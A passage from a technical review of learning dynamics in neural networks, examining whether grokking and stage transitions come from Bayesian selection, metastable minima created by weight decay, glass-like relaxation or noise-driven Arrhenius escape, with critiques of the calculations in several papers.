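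The formula doesn't explain as easily why some networks stayed at ridge regression. Since the memorising solution always has a slightly lower loss, the posterior should eventually favour it for any finite number of tasks, but this could take many examples. If the memorising solution's λ is higher by 20, then, ignoring the constants, the posterior switches to it at about 20,000 examples when its loss is lower by 0.01, and at about 250,000 when its loss is lower by 0.001. As with the 5-gon, the networks stayed in a phase that the posterior would eventually leave. Carroll and colleagues list four possible explanations: too little training, limited capacity, a loss of the ability to learn new things late in training, and a real difference between Bayesian selection and SGD. Their preliminary analysis didn't settle the question.

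### Faster to learn or better supported by the data

A temporary solution might also appear first because the network learns it faster. Carroll and colleagues describe a model by Nguyen and Reddy of transformers that classify items using either examples in the prompt or labels memorised in their weights. In the model, the network learns to use the examples faster, but regularisation that targets the mechanism behind this ability can later make the network rely on memorised labels instead. This resembles Ostwald's sequence because learning speed determines which solution appears first, and a separate pressure then favours the other.

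Chan and colleagues give a different explanation for the same classification problem, based on the amount of data. For rare classes, using the examples in the prompt is at first more accurate than relying on memory, but memory becomes more accurate once the network has seen enough examples of a class. The better solution changes as evidence accumulates, as in the Bayesian sequence, although the argument doesn't use the posterior.

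The regression experiments can't separate these kinds of explanation, because changing the number of tasks alters the difference in loss, the complexity of the memorising solution, and probably also how quickly the network can learn that solution. A better test would keep the data and architecture fixed and slow the learning of one of the two solutions, for example by lowering the learning rate of the weights it depends on. This wouldn't affect the posterior, so any change in the order of the stages would have to come from the dynamics.

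With the data distribution fixed, the transition from ridge regression to the memorising solution fits Ostwald's description if stability is measured by loss, because the less stable solution appears first and a more stable one replaces it. But the experiments don't show that ridge regression is metastable. The network may have been near a saddle, which it could leave by moving downhill in loss, as in saddle-to-saddle learning. In the runs with six or eight tasks, the error on new tasks dipped only partly towards that of ridge regression, which suggests that the network can move towards a solution without settling in it.

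Grokking goes in the opposite direction. A network first memorises its training examples and much later finds a general solution with about the same loss but lower complexity. Carroll and colleagues note that the usual trade-off between loss and λ can't account for this. If the losses are equal, the phase with the lower λ should be favoured from the start, apart from the constants. They add that the smaller terms in the free energy could still produce a crossing. For example, if the general solution's λ is lower by 10 but its constant c is higher by 60, perhaps because it needs weights that the prior makes improbable, it would take over at n = e⁶, or about 400 examples.

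A crossing of this kind could explain why a network needs a certain amount of data to favour the general solution, but not the long delay in a run whose training set never changes. With 1,000 data points, the posterior in this example favours the general solution by about 9,000 to 1 throughout the run, even while the network is memorising.

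## Tests for metastable states and activated escape in networks, 2023 to 2026

A barrier between the memorising solution and the general one could explain why a network takes so long to grok when its training set never changes. The memorising solution would then be metastable, and the network would stay there until noise carried it across. To test this, researchers have to show that a second minimum exists, measure the barrier and time the escapes.

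### How weight decay creates a second minimum

Theorists can prove that separate minima exist in linear networks with weight decay and at least three layers of weights. Take a single mode of strength s, and suppose each of three layers contributes the same weight w. The network has then learned w³ of the mode, and its loss is

L(w) = (s − w³)²/2 + 3βw²/2,

where β is the strength of the weight decay. For small w, fitting the data lowers the loss by about sw³, while weight decay raises it by 3βw²/2. The square of a small number is much larger than its cube, so the loss rises on both sides of w = 0. Zero is therefore a minimum, however weak the decay. Without weight decay it is a saddle. With only two layers, both terms are proportional to w², and zero is a minimum only if β is at least s.

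The slope is also zero wherever w⁴ − sw + β = 0. When β is small, this equation has two positive solutions. The smaller one is the top of a barrier and the larger one is the learned state. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, showed that the learned state has a lower loss than the state w = 0 when β is below (s/2)^(4/3), and that it disappears when β exceeds 3(s/4)^(4/3). The table gives both thresholds for two modes.

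| State of the mode | Strength 0.8 | Strength 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned state has the lower loss | β below 0.295 | β below 0.345 |
| Learned state exists, but zero has the lower loss | β from 0.295 to 0.351 | β from 0.345 to 0.411 |
| Only zero is a minimum | β above 0.351 | β above 0.411 |

If β rises slowly, a network that has learned the weaker mode keeps it until β reaches 0.351. If β then falls, the network doesn't recover the mode, because zero is still a minimum. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. Ladewig and colleagues note that noise can carry a network over the barrier, but they expect this to be rare.

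Their results assume that the directions of the modes line up with those of the input data, so that the modes don't interact. Even then, not every combination of learned and unlearned modes is a trap. A network that has learned a weaker mode but not a stronger one is at a saddle, and it can lower its loss by replacing the weaker mode with the stronger one.

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, had already proved that as weight decay weakens, the best solution moves away from zero continuously in networks with one hidden layer but jumps in networks with two or more. Physicists call the continuous change a second-order transition and the jump, as in freezing, a first-order transition.

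Ziyin and Ueda also trained networks from near zero by gradient descent with added random noise. The loss fell steadily in networks with one hidden layer, but in deeper networks it rose slightly before dropping sharply. They interpret this as escape from a local minimum and compare the height of the rise to latent heat. Activation energy would be a closer comparison, because latent heat is the energy difference between two phases, not the barrier between them. But the rise doesn't measure the barrier directly, because noise also raises the average loss of a network that stays in its minimum.

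The barrier to escaping the minimum at zero grows with depth. For a mode of strength 0.8 and β = 0.1, it is about 0.0008 with three layers and 0.013 with four. Ziyin and Ueda suggest penalising a higher power of the weights, which removes that minimum.

*Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* analyses a single nonlinear unit. When a scaled measure of the amount of data reaches 12, a second state appears with smaller weights and a lower error on new data. This state is metastable at first and becomes the favoured state when the measure reaches about 15. Strong enough weight decay removes the transition.

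### Droplets without a surface

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, argue that grokking is a first-order transition. They trained two-layer nonlinear networks with Langevin dynamics and found that memorisation and generalisation correspond to two minima of the free energy. A network with only two layers can have a second minimum if the rule is nonlinear. For example, if a hidden neuron with input weight w and output weight a is learning a cubic rule, the gain from learning is proportional to aw³. When both weights are near zero, this gain is smaller than the weight-decay penalty, which depends on the squares of the weights.

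*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the theory as two minima that exchange stability as regularisation or training time increases, and reports that Rubin and colleagues demonstrated hysteresis and mixed phases in simulations. Increasing regularisation can change which minimum is favoured, but training longer with the same data and regularisation can't. Training time matters only if the network starts in the less favoured minimum and needs time to escape it.

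In a mixed phase, droplets of the new phase coexist with the old one, as small crystals do with the liquid around them. Hidden neurons have no positions in space, so a droplet in a network is a group of neurons that have aligned with the rule while the others have not.

In classical nucleation theory, the barrier comes from the surface of the nucleus. The neurons in a hidden layer all feed the same output, and no two are closer together than any other two. A group of aligned neurons therefore has no surface, and the classical formula gives no critical size. Any barrier has to come from the difficulty of aligning individual neurons or from the way they share the remaining error.

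A droplet can stay small when its parts share the same mode. If many copies of the three-weight chain above work in parallel on a mode of strength 0.8, with β = 0.1, the first chain to leave zero learns about 0.69 of the 0.8. The remaining 0.11 is too weak for a second chain to have a learned state, so the others stay at zero. A crystal growing from solution also stops before it has used up all the material, once the concentration has fallen to the solubility. But the first chain makes it harder for the next to learn, whereas a crystal nucleus larger than the critical size makes it easier for more molecules to join.

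A model of learning as crystallisation needs a counterpart to surface energy. Researchers could test the idea by seeding, copying some of the aligned neurons from a network that generalises into one that still memorises. If small groups revert while larger ones persist and cause other neurons to align, there is a critical size. If a single copied neuron persists on its own, the barrier applies to individual neurons.

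A network can also learn a general solution late without a first-order transition. Rubin and colleagues mention an account by Varma and colleagues in which the general solution is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. This is kinetic control followed by thermodynamic control, and it doesn't require the network to cross a barrier.

### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

A liquid that cools too quickly to crystallise becomes a glass. Its molecules are out of equilibrium, and they can take a very long time to settle into a more stable arrangement. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, propose that memorisation resembles the rapid cooling and grokking the slow settling. (This is a different Zhang from the one who studied saddle-to-saddle learning.)

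They trained a one-layer transformer on three arithmetic problems modulo 67. It generalised late on x + y and x² + y, and never on x³ + xy² + y. To look for a barrier, they estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Their sampling method, Wang–Landau molecular dynamics, penalises combinations the network has already visited until it visits all of them equally often. The accumulated penalty at each combination then gives its entropy.

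A barrier would appear as a dip in entropy at intermediate test accuracies. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy and no rise in training loss between memorisation and generalisation. The test accuracy with the highest entropy changed continuously as the training loss fell, whereas a first-order transition would produce a jump. At low training loss, solutions that generalised occupied far more of the weight space than the solutions that ordinary training reached first.

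In a second experiment, they held the overall size of the weights fixed, a constraint already known to suppress grokking. Training then stayed close to the highest-entropy solutions throughout, as a slowly cooled liquid stays close to equilibrium.

They also built an optimiser, WanD, to find high-entropy solutions. It largely eliminated the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, without limiting the size of the weights. But it took about 2,000 steps to generalise, much the same as the standard optimiser AdamW, so it must have shortened the delay mainly by fitting the training data later.

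The entropy map is good evidence against a barrier that depends on test accuracy, but weaker evidence against barriers in general, because it reduces hundreds of thousands of weights to two coordinates. Suppose two valleys run side by side from low to high accuracy, with a ridge between them, and the first becomes very narrow at high accuracy. The map adds up the volume of both valleys at each accuracy, so it may not show a dip. A network in the first valley would still have to cross the ridge to generalise easily. Chemists have the same problem when they plot free energy against a badly chosen coordinate.

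Zhang and colleagues say that their results overturn the first-order account. But they didn't test the problems or the two-layer networks that Rubin and colleagues used, so both groups could be right about their own networks.

The comparison with glass also needs more support. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay partly to tiny gradients at low training loss, which would make downhill movement slow, and partly to an optimiser stuck in poor local minima. Only the second explanation requires barriers. One test for glassy behaviour would be to vary how quickly the network memorises and measure whether it then takes longer to generalise, since how a real glass relaxes depends on how it was cooled.

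More recent work has taken up both sides. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) adopts the glass account, in which general solutions are accessible and statistically favoured even while AdamW stays elsewhere. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) reports on networks disturbed during the plateau before grokking. The size of the disturbance affected how far the time of generalisation shifted. The test-loss barriers between disturbed and undisturbed networks shrank towards zero, which suggests the disturbance did not push them into separate basins. However, the study does not compare a memorising network with a generalising one.

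### Timed escapes from an engineered trap

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, timed escapes directly in a linear network with three layers of weights and ten units in each hidden layer. They count 170 weights, although the layer sizes they describe give 140. The data had two features, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, and 512 training examples.

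To build a trap, they first trained the network until it had learned both features. They then raised β to 0.361, where the network lost the weaker feature, and lowered β back to 0.32. This left the network at rank 1, using only one feature. They made a second trap at β = 0.43, which left the network at rank 0, using neither feature. They trained from each starting point with 50 random seeds, a learning rate of 0.08 and a batch size of 64.

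| Starting point | Time to reach rank 2 |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 10 epochs |
| Rank-1 trap | About 5,500 epochs |
| Rank-0 trap | More than 10,000 epochs, including over 7,000 at rank 0 |

They then timed escapes from the rank-1 trap at five lower learning rates, from 0.0005 to 0.005. If SGD has a temperature proportional to learning rate divided by batch size, the Arrhenius law predicts that the logarithm of the escape time rises linearly with batch size divided by learning rate. A linear fit to the five points had an R² of 0.991, and its slope gave a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05.

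Ersoy and Wiesner's calculated barrier of about 0.003 is too small because they place its top at w³ ≈ 0.41, which doesn't solve their own equation. The correct solutions are about 0.093 for the top and 0.343 for the learned state, which give a barrier of about 0.028. The fitted value is therefore about five times too large, rather than fifty.

They attribute the discrepancy to the many other directions in weight space, where they say the pass is wider than the trap. In Kramers' formula, these widths multiply the escape time by a constant, which moves an Arrhenius line up or down without changing its slope, so they can't change the fitted barrier. A wide pass would also make escape faster, when their explanation needs it to be slower.

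The discrepancy may instead come from the temperature scale, which was estimated from the trace of the gradient covariance. The trace sums the noise in every direction, but only noise along the escape route helps the network cross the barrier. If the estimate used this total instead of the average per direction, both the temperature and the fitted barrier would be too high.

The second problem is that, on this calculation, the supposed trap at rank 1 is the favoured state at β = 0.32, whereas Ersoy and Wiesner describe rank 2 as the global minimum. The learned state of the weaker feature exists but has a higher loss than the zero state, as the first table in this section shows. Rank 2 lies about 0.020 above rank 1, so the network would have to climb 0.028 to leave rank 1 but only 0.009 to return. The random starts quickly reached rank 2, which is the metastable state on this calculation.

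Small errors in the formula are unlikely to explain this. The weaker feature disappeared at β = 0.36 in their experiments, close to the calculated 0.351. Adjusting the point of equal loss by the same proportion moves it from 0.295 to about 0.302, still below 0.32. But entropy might favour rank 2. Ladewig and colleagues count 34 flat directions at rank 2 and 18 at rank 1 for a network of this width, so rank 2 could have the lower free energy at a high enough temperature.

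The value of β is also in some doubt, because the caption to the plot of these runs gives it as 0.03. At that value, rank 2 would have the lower loss, but the barrier out of the trap would be only about 0.00002.

### Whether the escape times fit the Arrhenius law

The range of learning rates is another difficulty. When the learning rate drops from 0.005 to 0.0005, the temperature falls tenfold, so the ratio of barrier to temperature rises tenfold. The Arrhenius law is reliable only when this ratio is at least a few units. If it were 3 at the highest rate, it would be 30 at the lowest, and escape would take about 500 billion times as long. Even if the escape times differed by a factor of 10,000, the ratio at the highest rate would be about 1, which is too low.

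The original trap doesn't easily fit the same line. Its learning rate of 0.08 is 16 to 160 times higher than those in the sweep. If the ratio was 1 at a rate of 0.005, it was about 0.06 at 0.08. A barrier that low relative to the temperature should hardly have held the network, but the network stayed for about 5,500 epochs. Lower learning rates also mean shorter steps, so even if the lower temperature had no effect, covering the same amount of training time would take 88,000 epochs at 0.005 and 880,000 at 0.0005, compared with the 20,000 epochs of the original trapping runs.

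The straight-line fit is weaker evidence for the Arrhenius law than its R² suggests. If there were no barrier and the number of epochs to escape were inversely proportional to the learning rate, a straight line through the same five points would still have an R² of about 0.91. The actual fit is better than that, but it can't establish the Arrhenius law, because Mori and colleagues' power law for escape also predicts a straight line on this plot.

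The spread of escape times across the 50 seeds could provide a better test. When escape is activated and rare, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so their standard deviation roughly equals their mean. If the network were leaving a saddle instead, runs from almost the same starting point would usually leave at similar times.

### Escape to a higher rank

Wang and Jacot proved that SGD can jump from a higher rank to a lower one but not back, at least for small enough learning rates. Ersoy and Wiesner report jumps from lower to higher rank. They list Wang and Jacot's paper in their references but don't discuss the conflict.

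Their learning rate may be too high for the theorem to apply. But the jumps are one-way because batch noise fades faster than weight decay as the weights shrink, and that doesn't depend much on the learning rate. At β = 0.32 and a learning rate of 0.08, the decay reduces each small weight of the missing feature by about 19% per epoch. After 100 epochs, the weight is about a billionth of its starting value, and no realistic batch could make it grow again. If the weight matrices have exactly rank 1 and line up with one another, no batch can raise the rank at all.

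An escape after 5,500 epochs is therefore hard to attribute to batch noise alone. The weaker feature may not have fully disappeared in the trap, or the training may have included another source of noise. Added noise of constant strength, which Ziyin and Ueda used, could restart the missing feature. Repeating the experiment while recording w throughout would show whether the feature disappears before it returns.

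A separate experiment resembles ordinary grokking more closely because it produces a gap between training and test error. Ersoy and Wiesner started the network at rank 1, with only 25 training examples and a much weaker decay, β = 0.0025. Both errors levelled off, with the test error higher, and then fell sharply after about 1,500 epochs. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that grokking doesn't require a memorising solution, because a linear network can't memorise these noisy data.

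However, noise may not have caused this escape. The batch size was 64 and the training set had only 25 examples, so unless the code drew examples repeatedly, every batch contained the whole set and the gradient had no batch noise. The top of the barrier was at only w ≈ 0.003, so if w started at about 0.01, it was already past the top. From there, taking one step per epoch at the stated learning rate of 0.1, the network would need roughly 1,500 epochs to learn the feature without any noise. The plateau could therefore be a slow downhill departure like those in saddle-to-saddle learning.

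Ersoy and Wiesner argue that the same mechanism probably operates in nonlinear networks, because those also have first-order transitions as weight decay varies. These transitions make traps plausible, but they don't show that SGD escapes the traps at Arrhenius rates. Ersoy and Wiesner predict that deeper networks should grok later and that the delay should depend exponentially on the ratio of batch size to learning rate. Both predictions could be tested on the arithmetic problems that Zhang and colleagues used.

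### Barriers that grow during training

Ersoy and Wiesner put the barrier in place before they start timing. In ordinary training, barriers may instead form as the network learns. Yang and colleagues, whose freezing experiments appeared in the section on SGD as a thermal process, based their two-valley model on this possibility.

In the model, one coordinate, y, measures progress in training and the other determines which valley the network is in. The barrier between the valleys starts at zero and grows in proportion to

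y²/(y + y_f)²,

where y_f sets how quickly it grows. The barrier reaches a quarter of its final height when y equals y_f, and about 80% when y is nine times y_f. The shares of the two valleys freeze when a crossing would take longer than the remaining change in the landscape allows.

Yang and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the frozen shares. If one valley is γ times as flat as the other, the odds of ending in the first valley are proportional to the noise strength raised to the power (γ − 1)/2. Doubling the noise strength multiplies the odds by about 1.4 when γ is 2, and by 2 when γ is 3. The formula applies only when the noise is weak enough for freezing to occur.

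Their MNIST experiments covered learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs of each combination from the same initial weights. Stronger noise still delayed freezing after they allowed for the different step sizes, and it also left the final solutions more widely spread. The loss rose along straight lines between the solutions of different runs, but a curved path might avoid these barriers.

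This kind of freezing doesn't readily explain grokking. In most settings, the network had settled into a valley by the time it classified every training image correctly, and grokking begins after that point. The two are compatible only if the network leaves its frozen valley much later, or if the memorising and general solutions lie in the same valley. In the second case, the delay would come from slow movement along the valley, with no barrier to cross.
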